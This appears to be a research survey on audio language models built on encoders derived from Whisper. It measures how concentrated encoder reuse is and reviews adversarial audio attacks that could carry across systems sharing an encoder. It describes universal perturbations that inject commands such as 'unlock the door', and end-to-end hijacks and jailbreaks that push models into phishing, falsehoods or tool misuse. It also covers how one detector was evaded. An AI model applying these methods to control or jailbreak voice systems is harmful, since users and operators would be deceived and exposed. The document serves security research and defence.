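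Whisper also suited developers with little data of their own. The 2023 paper *Investigating Pre-trained Audio Encoders in the Low-Resource Condition* compared its encoder with wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM, two encoders trained on speech without transcripts. Whisper did much better at spotting keywords and at recognizing what a speaker wanted, where it learned about ten times as fast as wav2vec 2.0. It transcribed speech well after training on only 1% of the available examples. It did badly at telling speakers apart, probably because it was originally trained to get the words right, which depends little on who is speaking. Some developers therefore add a second encoder and keep Whisper for the words.

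### The encoders in 24 systems

The broadest count is in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (Arora, Chang and colleagues, 2025), which lists the components of 43 models. Of the 24 that add speech input to a text language model, 14 use Whisper directly, and two more inherit it because they are fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen audio models. None of the eight surveyed models that learn from speech alone uses Whisper, and six of them use HuBERT, an encoder from Meta. Whisper therefore dominates only one branch of the field, the models that add speech input to a text language model, but that branch includes most of the systems discussed so far.

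The next table also lists 24 systems, only four of which appear in the survey. The 24 systems are well-known models and releases from 2026, not a random sample. "Developer" in the last column means the developer's own report or model card names the encoder.

| System | Developer | Date | Encoder | Degree of reuse | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Tsinghua University, ByteDance | 2024 | Whisper-large-v2 and BEATs | Frozen | Other researchers |
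| Qwen2-Audio | Alibaba | 2024 | Whisper-large-v3 | Fine-tuned | Developer |
| GLM-4-Voice | Zhipu AI | 2024 | Tokenizer made from Whisper-large-v3 | Altered and retrained | Developer |
| Ultravox | Fixie AI | 2024 | Whisper | Varies by version | Developer |
| Freeze-Omni | Tencent and universities | 2024 | Its own | None | Developer |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Microsoft | 2025 | A Conformer | None known | Other researchers |
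| Qwen2.5-Omni | Alibaba | 2025 | Qwen2-Audio's | Altered and fine-tuned | Developer |
| Kimi-Audio | Moonshot AI | 2025 | Whisper and the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer | Whisper part fine-tuned | Developer |
| Granite-Speech | IBM | 2025 | IBM's own Conformer | None | Developer |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | Chinese Academy of Sciences | 2025 | Whisper-large-v3 | Unclear | Other researchers |
| MERaLiON-2 | A*STAR (Singapore) | 2025 | Whisper, version disputed | Fine-tuned | Developer, contradicted by others |
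| Gemma 3n | Google | 2025 | Based on Google's Universal Speech Model | None from Whisper | Developer |
| Voxtral | Mistral AI | 2025 | Whisper-large-v3 | Frozen in first stage | Developer |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | NVIDIA | 2025 | AF-Whisper, from Whisper-large-v3 | Fine-tuned | Other researchers |
| Qwen3-Omni | Alibaba | 2025 | AuT | Trained from scratch | Developer |
| OmniVinci | NVIDIA | 2025 | AF-Whisper | Descendant reused | Developer |
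| HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni | Naver | January 2026 | Qwen2-Audio's | Frozen | Developer |
| Qwen3-ASR | Alibaba | January 2026 | AuT | Built on Qwen3-Omni | Developer |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | Alibaba | April 2026 | A new AuT | Trained from scratch | Developer |
| xVox-Audio-Captioner | Salesforce | 2026 | Whisper-large-v3 | Fine-tuned | Developer |
| LongCat-Next | Meituan | 2026 | Tokenizer containing Whisper | Codebook added | Developer |
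| Audex | NVIDIA | July 2026 | AF-Whisper | Descendant reused | Developer |
| MERaLiON-3 | A*STAR | 2026 | Derived from Whisper-large-v3 | Unclear | Converted copy |
| Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR | Alibaba | October 2026 | A new encoder | None | Developer |
| Current voice products | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon | 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Names don't reliably show whether two encoders are related. IBM and Microsoft both use Conformers, but a Conformer is a type of network design, so the two encoders may share no weights. HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni and Audex have unrelated names, yet both use encoders that started as Whisper-large-v3. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) describes taking the encoder from Qwen2-Audio and keeping it frozen, and *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes how Audex adopts AF-Whisper from Audio Flamingo 3.

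"Fine-tuned" also covers several arrangements. *ALAS* (2025) compares four of these models stage by stage. Alibaba first trained Qwen2-Audio's encoder together with the language model, then froze the encoder during instruction tuning. NVIDIA trained Audio Flamingo 3's encoder in the second stage and froze it afterwards. For Qwen2.5-Omni (2025), Alibaba continued training the encoder and restricted its attention to two-second blocks, so the encoder processes each moment of a recording using only information from the same block. This restriction changes how a disturbance spreads through the encoder, even where the weights remain similar.

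Sources disagree about which version of Whisper MERaLiON-2 uses as its encoder. *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a study of attacks on audio language models, identifies Whisper-large-v3 as the encoder in MERaLiON-2, LLaMA-Omni2, Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. The programmers who added MERaLiON-2 to llama.cpp, a program for running models, describe a large-v2 encoder in *mtmd : add MERaLiON-2 multimodal audio support*. The confusion may come from the first model in the series, which used large-v2 fine-tuned on Singaporean speech (*MERaLiON-AudioLLM*, 2024). Anyone with the model file could settle the matter by checking the encoder's first layer, which takes an 80-band spectrogram in large-v2 and a 128-band one in large-v3.

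The same institute had also developed its own encoder. In *MERaLiON-SpeechEncoder*, Huzaifah, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained it from scratch on 200,000 hours of speech without transcripts and reported that it was competitive with leading encoders. The 2026 model still appears to use an encoder derived from Whisper-large-v3, which is listed on the Hugging Face card for a converted copy, *MERaLiON 3 10B MLX 8bit*.

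### What the largest companies disclose

The table's last row may matter most, because these five companies' products reach so many people. Older publications give a few hints about their encoders. Google's first Gemini report (2023) mentioned audio features from the company's own Universal Speech Model, and Meta's Llama 3 report (2024) described a billion-parameter speech encoder that Meta had trained itself. Both companies have since released newer models, so these reports do not establish what their products contain today.

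OpenAI created Whisper, but that alone is weak evidence that its current voice products use Whisper's encoder. A company with the data and computing power to train Whisper could also train a replacement. There is no comparable evidence for Anthropic or Amazon.

Some commercial products are easier to trace because they have published variants, which Chen and colleagues mention. These variants are only indirect evidence about a product's encoder, since a company can replace the encoder in its hosted service without telling users.

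### Developers in 2026: new encoders and new descendants

Alibaba is the clearest example of a developer that has stopped using Whisper. It replaced Whisper in Qwen3-Omni, then trained another encoder from scratch for Qwen3.5-Omni. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) says this encoder was trained on 40 million hours of audio, with text generated by Qwen3-ASR. Alibaba built Qwen3-ASR on Qwen3-Omni, according to the *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). The newer encoder is therefore indirectly linked to the older one through its training data, although it did not inherit any weights.

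Alibaba's encoders may also become shared components. *OmniCodec* (2026) describes a system for compressing speech, music and other sounds that uses the Qwen3-Omni encoder, AuT, to extract meaning from the audio. If other developers do the same, the field will depend less on Whisper but could become just as concentrated around two encoders, or eventually around AuT alone.

All five 2026 systems in the table from developers other than Alibaba still contain a descendant of Whisper. NVIDIA's choice of encoder for *OmniVinci* (2025) shows how this happens. Its engineers tested Qwen2-Audio's encoder and AF-Whisper, and picked AF-Whisper because it performed better on speech and other sounds. Both came from Whisper-large-v3, so the system would have contained a Whisper descendant either way.

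A contest at the 2026 Interspeech conference encouraged the same behavior. Teams submitted audio encoders for use in audio language models, and *The Interspeech 2026 Audio Encoder Capability Challenge for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports that encoders already trained inside such a model worked best. The top two teams in the first track each combined the encoders of Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3. Both encoders descend from Whisper, so they are not independent sources. A team that listed no pretrained encoder came 22nd in both tracks.

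Other researchers are adapting Whisper to handle more than speech. For *Whisper-AuT*, engineers at Salesforce fine-tuned Whisper-large-v3 on about 20 million samples, 80% of them speech and the rest music and environmental sounds. The fine-tuning took about 23 hours on eight GPUs. To test the new encoder, they froze it and trained a simple classifier on its output. Accuracy at recognizing environmental sounds rose from 54.5% with the original encoder to 77.5%, and accuracy on spoken keywords rose from 87.6% to 88.3%. Salesforce expects the new encoder to make audio language models cheaper to train, but had not yet tested this in a complete system.

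*UniWhisper* (2026) follows a similar plan. Its developers attached Whisper-large-v3's encoder to a small language model from Alibaba, froze the language model, and trained the encoder further. Projects like these give other developers more Whisper-derived encoders to adopt.

A more radical option is to omit the audio encoder. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a language model that takes spectrograms as input with no separate encoder. Its average word error rate on a public benchmark was 7.12%, compared with 6.97% for a similar system whose encoder was trained from random starting weights. On internal tests, removing the encoder raised the error rate from 12.52% to 13.93% when training data was limited, but the gap shrank greatly with more data. The version that scored 7.12% started from parameters taken from Phi-4-Multimodal, so a system without an encoder can still inherit parameters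 from another company's audio model.

Feeding raw waveforms directly into a language model, as some of Google's Gemma models do, is hard for small developers. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) reports an attempt inspired by those models. The researchers froze their language model and trained only a small part around it. The system wrote fluent text unrelated to the recording, with a word error rate near 94%. The design worked after they added a frozen Whisper-small encoder.

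### Measuring concentration

Economists measure the concentration of a market by adding up the squares of the firms' shares, and the same calculation works for encoders:

C = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²,

where sᵢ is the share of systems that use encoder i. The index is 1 if every system uses the same encoder and 1/n if n encoders have equal shares. It is also the probability that two systems picked at random, with the same system allowed twice, use the same encoder.

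Suppose first that every Whisper descendant counts as Whisper. Of the 24 identified systems in the table, 16 then belong to one group. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-ASR form a group of two, and the other six systems are on their own. The index is

(16² + 2² + 6 × 1²) / 24² = 266/576 ≈ 0.46.

Now suppose that each fine-tuned descendant counts as a separate encoder. HyperCLOVA still shares an encoder with Qwen2-Audio, and the three NVIDIA systems share AF-Whisper, assuming that OmniVinci and Audex use it unchanged. Qwen3-Omni and Qwen3-ASR remain together, which leaves 17 systems on their own:

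(2² + 3² + 2² + 17 × 1²) / 24² = 34/576 ≈ 0.06.

| Systems counted | How encoders are grouped | Index |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | Whisper descendants together | 0.46 |
| Newest system from each of the 16 developers | Whisper descendants together | 0.49 |
| The eight from 2026 | Whisper descendants together | 0.44 |
| All 24 | Fine-tuned descendants separate | 0.06 |

The choice of systems makes little difference to the result, but the treatment of fine-tuning changes it almost eightfold. The higher figure, 0.46, is the better guide to the risk if an attack on the public Whisper also works on most of its fine-tuned descendants, while 0.06 is better if each descendant needs its own attack.

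The higher figure also counts all versions of Whisper as one encoder. If large-v2 is counted separately, SALMONN leaves the Whisper group and the index drops to 0.41. Systems with two encoders are also hard to classify. Kimi-Audio contains both a fine-tuned Whisper encoder and the GLM-4-Voice tokenizer, and the lower figure leaves out its link with GLM-4-Voice.

### Weighting by downloads and use

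These calculations weight every system equally, although some have many more users than others. Weighting by downloads is one possible correction. Mixpeek's *MERaLiON 2 3B*, an undated page from a software vendor, lists 7.0 million monthly downloads for Whisper-large-v3-turbo, 4.9 million for Whisper-large-v3 and 9,000 for the smaller MERaLiON-2 model. If each model counts as a separate encoder, the index for these three is 0.33 with equal weights. It rises to 0.51 when weighted by downloads, because MERaLiON-2 has less than 0.1% of the total. If all three count as Whisper, the index is 1 with either weighting.

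These figures show that Whisper is popular, but they are weak evidence of how many audio language models contain it, since many people download Whisper only to transcribe recordings. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, because an automated test that fetches the same file every hour adds hundreds of downloads a month, and a company can download a model once and serve millions of callers with it.

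Weighting by the number of spoken requests would be better, but companies rarely publish it. Suppose, for illustration, that the 24 systems together handle 10% of all spoken requests and the five companies in the table's last row handle 18% each. If each of the five uses its own unrelated encoder, the index with Whisper descendants grouped together is about 0.17. If all five use Whisper, it is about 0.93. A count of published models therefore cannot show whether most of the world's spoken requests pass through one encoder or many.

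### Tracing components through model cards and bills of materials

Studies of Hugging Face suggest that a model's ancestry becomes harder to trace as models pass from one developer to the next. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Hamidah Oderinwale and Jon Kleinberg examined 1.86 million models on the site and used their model cards to build family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. Documentation tended to become shorter and more standardized further down a tree, with more text copied from templates or generated automatically.

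They also found that two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. The comparison used recorded traits, such as license and language, and did not test how the models fail. Still, two Whisper descendants that different companies have trained for similar purposes might share weaknesses that the original lacks, and this is worth checking.

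In a 2023 study, Wenxin Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 people who reuse models from Hugging Face. The interviewees complained that information about the models was missing and that the models performed worse than their developers had claimed.

An audio encoder's origin can also become harder to trace when somebody extracts it from a larger system. FlexiSLM's *Qwen2.5-Omni Audio Encoder* contains only the encoder from Alibaba's model. Its name identifies the immediate source, but developers have to check Qwen2.5-Omni's report to learn whether the encoder descends from Whisper.

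A bill of materials would make such searches easier. In software, this is a machine-readable list of a product's components, which lets a company quickly check whether a newly discovered flaw affects the product. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, added support for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. CycloneDX also has a field for a component's ancestors, so a complete entry for HyperCLOVA could name both Qwen2-Audio's encoder and that encoder's ancestor, Whisper-large-v3.

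The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of products with digital components to draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components. Its main duties apply from December 2027. If a company treated an audio encoder as a component and met only this minimum, HyperCLOVA's list could name the Qwen2-Audio encoder and omit Whisper, on which that encoder is based. For systems it classes as high-risk, the EU's AI Act goes further and requires developers to document which third-party pretrained systems they used and how they modified them. Neither law requires companies to publish these records, so outside researchers may not be able to see them.

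### How far descendants have diverged

Even a complete list of components would give only the names of an encoder's ancestors. To find out how much an encoder has changed, a researcher needs the weights. One simple measure compares the size of the change with the size of the original:

d = ‖W′ − W‖ / ‖W‖,

where W stands for the original encoder's weights, W′ for the fine-tuned ones, and the bars for the square root of the sum of squares. A frozen copy has d = 0. The measure works only if both encoders have the same layout, so it cannot directly compare Whisper-large-v2 with Whisper-large-v3, whose first layers differ in size.

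A small d does not guarantee similar behavior, because fine-tuning might change a few weights that matter greatly for one kind of sound. It might also change many weights that hardly affect the output. It is more informative to compare the vectors that both encoders produce from the same recordings, including recordings altered to cause errors. This requires access to both encoders, which rules out closed products.

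The Hugging Face model card for Whisper-large-v3-turbo doesn't make clear whether turbo has the same encoder weights as large-v3. The card describes turbo as the same model with fewer decoder layers, but also as a fine-tuned version. If the fine-tuning changed only the decoder, every system built on turbo's encoder uses exactly the same encoder weights as systems built on large-v3's. If it also changed the encoder, an attack computed on one encoder would have to transfer to the other to work on both.

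## Experiments on systems that share an encoder

Two products that contain the same encoder could share a flaw. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compute an attack on one system and try it on another. Several teams have done parts of this experiment since 2024, but apparently none has computed an attack from a shared encoder alone and tried it on systems from two companies.

### An attack computed from the encoder alone

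The encoder-only attack that Ziv and colleagues published in December 2025 starts with a target recording, in which a synthetic voice speaks the phrase the attacker wants the system to hear. The attacker then looks for one faint perturbation that makes the encoder treat almost any speech as if it were the target recording. With E for the encoder, x for a user's recording, δ for the perturbation and t for the target recording, the aim is

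E(x + δ) ≈ E(t) for most x.

The encoder's output has to match the target phrase at each moment from beginning to end. The calculation does not use the language model.

Ziv and colleagues used recordings of people reading audiobooks to compute three perturbations for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, each meant to make the model transcribe a different phrase chosen by the attacker. They then added each perturbation to 1,000 new recordings from each of three collections and counted how often Qwen2-Audio transcribed the attacker's phrase.

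| Target phrase | Telephone-style speech in three accents | Harder audiobook readings | One-second keywords | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hey Qwen" | 78% | 79% | 61% | 73% |
| "Unlock the door" | 98% | 95% | 86% | 93% |
| "I will delete your data" | 92% | 89% | 94% | 92% |
| Any of the three, with random noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Random noise with the same maximum loudness as the perturbations never produced a target phrase in five draws. The attack therefore depends on the exact shape of the perturbation rather than on general damage to the sound. It also works across speakers and accents, which makes it universal in the sense defined earlier.

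To count as a success, a transcript had to match the target phrase exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and spacing, so one that also contained some of the user's own words was a failure. The only exception was "Hey Qwen", for which spellings such as "quinn" were also accepted.

The test was lenient in another respect, because it measured only what the model transcribed. Ziv and colleagues call the three tasks unauthorized activation, command injection and behavioral hijacking, but Qwen2-Audio was not connected to a lock it could open or data it could delete. An assistant that transcribes "unlock the door" may still require a PIN. The experiment shows that an attacker can control what Qwen2-Audio transcribes without touching its language model, but not that the model would then do something unsafe.

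Ziv and colleagues also ran an end-to-end attack for comparison, but they compared only speed and memory use. The encoder-only calculation was 3.7 times as fast and needed half the memory. Without success rates for both attacks, their results don't show how much an attacker's success rate drops when the attack ignores the language model.

### Whose copy of Whisper?

Ziv and colleagues describe the encoder in Qwen2-Audio as Whisper-large-v3, but Alibaba fine-tuned it. The name could therefore refer to OpenAI's original weights or Alibaba's modified copy, and Ziv and colleagues do not specify which they used to compute their perturbations. They describe a set-up in which Qwen2-Audio's language model is inactive while the encoder runs, which fits Alibaba's copy better but doesn't confirm that they used it.

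If they used OpenAI's original encoder, the attack still worked after Alibaba's fine-tuning, and other fine-tuned descendants of Whisper may well be vulnerable to the same perturbation. If they used Alibaba's fine-tuned copy, the result shows only that an attacker who has a system's exact encoder can control what that system hears. Which of the previous section's two estimates of concentration applies, 0.46 or 0.06, also depends on which encoder they used.

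### Whether the attack survives compression

Audio often passes through a codec, a program that compresses sound, before it reaches a model. Messaging apps and internet calls commonly use a codec called Opus. Compression discards details that listeners hardly notice, which may include a faint perturbation.

The equations in Ziv and colleagues' paper add the perturbation to the waveform before it reaches the encoder, and use the encoder's internal vectors only to measure success during the calculation. An attacker therefore only has to supply a sound file, but the perturbation is exposed to compression like any other change to a waveform. Ziv and colleagues did not test compression. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) instead describe the attack as altering the encoder's internal state after the codec has run, and claim that it therefore trivially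 survives compression. That would require an attacker to tamper with the running product, so their description makes the attack seem less practical than it is.

Roh and colleagues built an attack that changes parts of the sound that codecs tend to preserve, and compared it with an ordinary waveform attack prepared for the same compression. Both were designed to make Qwen2-Audio, acting as a bank's voice agent, produce a sentence chosen by the attacker.

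| Compression | Attack designed for codecs | Waveform attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 16 kilobits a second | 10% | 2% |
| Opus, 64 kilobits a second | 80% | 24% |
| Opus, 192 kilobits a second | 88% | 26% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits a second | 88% | 24% |
| AAC, 128 kilobits a second | 2% | 0% |

Roh and colleagues conclude that compression defeats waveform attacks, which is probably true at the lowest bitrate. But the waveform attack's success on Opus stayed between 22% and 26% from 64 to 192 kilobits a second, even though the codec discards far less at the higher rate. Something other than compression seems to have limited its success at those bitrates. The attack also had to produce long, exact banking sentences. Ziv and colleagues' attack might do better because it used phrases of two to five words. But Roh and colleagues cite an earlier waveform attack on audio language models that failed almost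 completely under a neural codec. Compression probably weakens the encoder-only attack, but it is unclear by how much.

Results with AAC, a codec common in streaming, differed among three models whose encoders all descend from Whisper-large-v3. In the banking test, the attack designed for codecs succeeded at most 2% of the time against Qwen2-Audio and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, but 54% to 66% of the time against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni. Roh and colleagues also measured how far AAC moved the encoder's output, as a fraction of the distance the attack had moved it. This fraction was 0.10 to 0.14 for Qwen2-Audio and 0.07 to 0.09 for Qwen2.5-Omni, so the two encoders responded differently to AAC despite their common ancestry.

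### The same encoder with a different language model

The best evidence on the effect of changing the language model comes from AudioHijack, an end-to-end attack that Chen and colleagues published in April 2026. It computes each perturbation through the encoder and language model together. The altered recording makes the model begin its answer with words the attacker chose, and the model then tends to act on those words as if the user had asked it to. Each perturbation is specific to one recording but works with many user requests, whereas Ziv and colleagues' perturbations work with many recordings.

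On 13 models running on the researchers' own computers, the attack's average success rate ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on the misbehavior. The main exception was SpeechGPT, at 15% to 42%. It maps all sound to 1,000 distinct tokens, compared with more than 16,300 in the other discrete-token systems, and Chen and colleagues suggest that this smaller set limited the attack.

They then sent altered recordings to three commercial models. They computed the attacks on Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal and Mistral AI's Voxtral Mini using the published version of each model, and reused the Voxtral Mini recordings to attack Voxtral Small. According to Chen and colleagues, the two Voxtral models share an encoder, but Small's language model has 24 billion parameters and Mini's has 3 billion.

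| Misbehavior | Phi-4-Multimodal | Voxtral Mini | Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims it cannot hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuses a harmless request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| States a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passes on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopts a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuses a tool, such as email | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

These rates are higher than an attacker should expect from untested recordings. For each misbehavior, Chen and colleagues sent only 50 recordings, all of which had already worked on the published model.

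Microsoft's result shows that an attack can carry over from a published model to the hosted version of the same model, even though the researchers did not know how the service formats its tool instructions. It reveals little about shared encoders, because the two versions also share a language model. Phi-4-Multimodal also has no known link to Whisper.

The comparison between the two Voxtral models is more useful. Average success fell from 72% to 45% when the language model changed, so an end-to-end attack can still partly work after such a change. The remaining successes may be due to the shared encoder or to other similarities between the models. Mistral AI built both with the same kind of adapter and probably much the same training. The encoders may also differ, since Mistral AI froze Voxtral's encoder only during the first pass of training.

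Some of the remaining successes may also be unrelated to the attacker's chosen words, because a model might claim it can't hear a badly distorted recording or decline to help. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the hosted models do this with unaltered or randomly distorted recordings. A model is very unlikely to produce a specific phishing link by accident, and the success rate for phishing links fell from 52% to 14%.

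The language model can also stop an attack that has passed the encoder. In the local tests, Chen and colleagues tried to make Voxtral Mini look up the user's calendar and email it to a stranger. The attack succeeded only 59% of the time, largely because the model often asked the user to confirm before sending the email.

Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to both companies. They acknowledge that their attack does not carry over well enough between model families.

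### Attempts to detect the attack

Chen and colleagues also tested five ways of detecting or resisting AudioHijack:

- Warning the model about hidden instructions, with examples, lowered the attack's success by less than seven percentage points for most misbehaviors.
- Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the user's request caught 28% of attacks and raised a false alarm on 4% of ordinary recordings. It almost never caught an attack that made the model refuse or claim to hear nothing.
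- Hiding part of the audio from the language model and watching how much its predictions changed was more promising. The detector gave an attacked recording a higher score than a clean one 71% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.
- Distorting the recording slightly and watching for the same kind of change did little better than guessing, at under 60%.
- Measuring how the language model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request worked best. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

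The last result weakened once the attacker knew about the detector. Chen and colleagues reduced how strongly the altered recording drew the model's attention, and the detector then caught only 69% of attacks. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

The best detector depends on the internals of a particular language model, so each company would have to build its own. Ziv and colleagues recommend checks at the encoder instead. Companies could share such a check as easily as they share the encoder, although an attacker with a copy of both could practice evading the check.

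### Four models descended from Whisper

The widest transfer test among related encoders comes from GRM, a jailbreak that Wang and colleagues published in 2026. They computed a universal perturbation on each of four models and applied it to the other three. The test used 104 harmful requests read by a synthetic voice, and a separate model judged whether the answers were unsafe.

When the researchers attacked the model they had used to compute the perturbation, 82% to 92% of answers were unsafe. For most pairs of models, the attack succeeded less often when they used a perturbation computed on one model against the other. The exceptions were perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-Omni, which produced unsafe answers 71% of the time on LLaMA-Omni2, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and 70% of the time on Singapore's MERaLiON-2.

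These two figures look like common-mode failures across institutions, but they have to be compared with how often the models answered the same requests without an attack. Both Qwen models did so 19% of the time, LLaMA-Omni2 26% and MERaLiON-2 7%. The written prompt that Wang and colleagues list for the attacks encouraged such answers with instructions to open with a compliant phrase and give detailed steps.

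Wang and colleagues also tested two older jailbreak methods that edit the sound of a request at random, without any calculation on the target model. These methods provide a more demanding comparison. The word error rates in the table measure how much each change damaged the transcription of ordinary speech.

| Change to the recording | LLaMA-Omni2: unsafe answers | LLaMA-Omni2: word error rate | MERaLiON-2: unsafe answers | MERaLiON-2: word error rate |
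|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
| Random edit, Best-of-N method | 68% | 75% | 51% | 54% |
| Random edit, Jailbreak-AudioBench | 52% | 31% | 44% | 13% |
| Perturbation from Qwen2.5-Omni | 71% | 43% | 70% | 29% |
| Perturbation from the model itself | 82% | 16% | 92% | 7% |

On LLaMA-Omni2, the transferred perturbation did barely better than a random edit, so general damage to the sound could explain most of its success. General damage is a less convincing explanation on MERaLiON-2, where the perturbation beat the stronger random edit by 19 percentage points while harming transcription less. However, Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation covered every pitch band, whereas those for the other models covered fewer than half. Wang and colleagues suggest that this broader coverage may explain both the better transfer and the worse transcription.

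Wang and colleagues state that all four models use Whisper-large-v3 as their encoder. This is accurate only in the sense that the encoders derive from it, since at least three of the four had been trained further, and LLaMA-Omni2's may have been too. Sources disagree about which version of Whisper MERaLiON-2 uses, but the experiment suggests large-v3, because Wang and colleagues applied the same 128-band perturbations to all four models and large-v2 accepts only 80 bands.

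Qwen2.5-Omni's perturbation transferred best, even though Alibaba had both retrained the model's encoder and restricted its attention. If closeness to the original Whisper decided which attacks transfer, this perturbation should have been the least likely to work on other models.

Another result suggests that the models' weaknesses differ. Wang and colleagues calculated which pitch bands mattered most for jailbreaking each model, relative to their importance for transcription, and found different bands for each model. The difference may come from the language models, the encoders or both, because the whole system determines which bands matter.

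In a second negative result, Roh and colleagues report that their perturbations for Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and Audio Flamingo 3 did not transfer among the three models, but they give no figures. Two of the models come from Alibaba and one from NVIDIA, so this is the closest published experiment to a test across large companies. Like GRM, the experiment used an end-to-end attack on fine-tuned encoders.

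### Transfer between sizes of Whisper

An older experiment shows that an attack can transfer poorly even between models from the same developer. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a sound lasting less than a second that made Whisper write nothing when played before any speech. The sound imitated the special marker that Whisper uses to end a transcript. They computed a separate sound for each of eight Whisper models, and each sound silenced the model it was computed for on 97.8% to 99.7% of new recordings.

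Raina and colleagues tested whether attack sounds for one size of Whisper worked on another. The success rate was 0% in all six pairings they tried among the tiny, base, small and medium models, and the transcripts were as long as they would have been without an attack.

The researchers' explanation is that the marker corresponds to no real sound. A word such as "zoo" has similar neighbors in every Whisper model's internal vocabulary because its sound is the same for all of them. The marker has no sound to determine its position among these words, so its position differs from model to model. This explanation is incomplete, because the attack also failed when the marker's position varied little. The researchers set a threshold for how much the position could vary between two models before they would rule out a sound that works on both. In five of the six pairings, the variation was below the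 threshold, yet the attack still failed.

Differences between the encoders may explain the rest. Whisper models of different sizes have the same general design and similar training data, but their layers have different dimensions, so they do not contain copies of one another's weights. This is the loosest degree of reuse, in which a developer trains a new encoder on similar data. The failure to transfer is therefore weak evidence about products that share the same frozen encoder.

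Raina and colleagues made one sound work on more than one model size by computing it on several models. A sound computed on the English-only tiny, base and small models silenced tiny and base at least 98% of the time but never silenced small. A sound computed on all four sizes silenced tiny and medium but not base or small. With these sounds, an attacker needs three attacks to silence all four models, which puts systemic adversarial robustness at 0.75 or lower. Other kinds of attack can also transfer between sizes. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that altered speech made with Whisper-small also fooled Whisper-tiny and Whisper-large.

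Another of their tests kept the encoder the same and changed the task. They took sounds computed to silence Whisper during English transcription and used them while it translated French, German, Russian or Korean speech into English. The tiny model still produced no output at least 94% of the time, but the medium model did so for only 11% of French recordings and 51% of German ones. The change of language may account for part of the drop. Still, an attack aimed at a particular output can fail when the rest of the system does something different, even if the encoder's weights are identical.

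Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) extended the muting attack to audio language models in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*. They computed one sound for Qwen2-Audio and another of the same length for IBM's Granite-Speech, whose encoder is unrelated to Whisper. The sounds silenced Qwen2-Audio on 100% of recordings and Granite-Speech on 98.5%. When the models compared several candidate answers before choosing one, Qwen2-Audio still fell silent 99.9% of the time, but Granite-Speech did so only 46% of the time. One method can therefore work on many systems with no encoder in common, but a shared flaw requires the same sound to work on several systems.

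### Why the two kinds of attack should transfer differently

Nearly all these transfer tests used end-to-end attacks, which probably understates the danger from a shared encoder. In an end-to-end attack, the attacker optimizes the audio to make the whole system produce chosen words, so the result can depend on quirks of that system's adapter and language model. A second company's adapter may suppress the distortion in the encoder's output, or its language model may interpret it differently. The attack can therefore fail even when both companies use identical encoders.

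An encoder-only attack tries to match E(t), the encoder's output when someone actually speaks the target phrase. Every system with the same frozen encoder produces this output when a user says the phrase, and a useful product has to interpret it correctly. An attack that matched E(t) perfectly would therefore work on every such product that understands the phrase, whatever language model it used. Real matches are imperfect, and language models may differ in how they interpret imperfect matches.

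Fine-tuning weakens the argument, and a short calculation shows how. Let E be the public encoder, on which the attacker computes the perturbation, and E′ a company's fine-tuned copy. The distance by which the attack misses its target in the copy satisfies

‖E′(x + δ) − E′(t)‖ ≤ ‖E(x + δ) − E(t)‖ + ‖E′(x + δ) − E(x + δ)‖ + ‖E′(t) − E(t)‖.

The attacker has made the first term on the right small. The other two measure how much fine-tuning changed the encoder's output for the altered recording and for the target phrase, and both are zero if the encoder is frozen. The sum is an upper limit, so the actual miss may be smaller. For example, if fine-tuning shifted both outputs by the same amount in the same direction, the shifts would cancel and the attack would work as well as before. But altered recordings are unlike the speech that companies use for fine-tuning, and the encoder's output for them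 could change unpredictably.

The argument gives no reason to expect transfer between unrelated encoders. *SoundBreak* (2026) reports that perturbations targeting one encoder's output have much less effect on other encoders.

Encoder-only attacks are better suited to hidden commands than to jailbreaks. They can make a system interpret audio as something a person could have said, but a model that refuses a harmful request when a user speaks it should also refuse when an attacker simulates the same speech. A jailbreak such as GRM has to make the language model comply, so the attacker usually needs to include the language model when computing the attack.

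### The missing comparison across companies

These experiments do not include an encoder-only attack tested on products from several companies. For such a test, researchers would compute a perturbation on one public encoder and add it to the same recordings for three groups of systems: those with an exact frozen copy of that encoder, those with fine-tuned descendants, and those with unrelated encoders. The groups would need similar error rates on unaltered speech. Testing random noise of equal loudness would show how much of the effect came from general damage to the audio, and running an end-to-end attack on the same systems would test the prediction that it transfers less well than the encoder-only attack.

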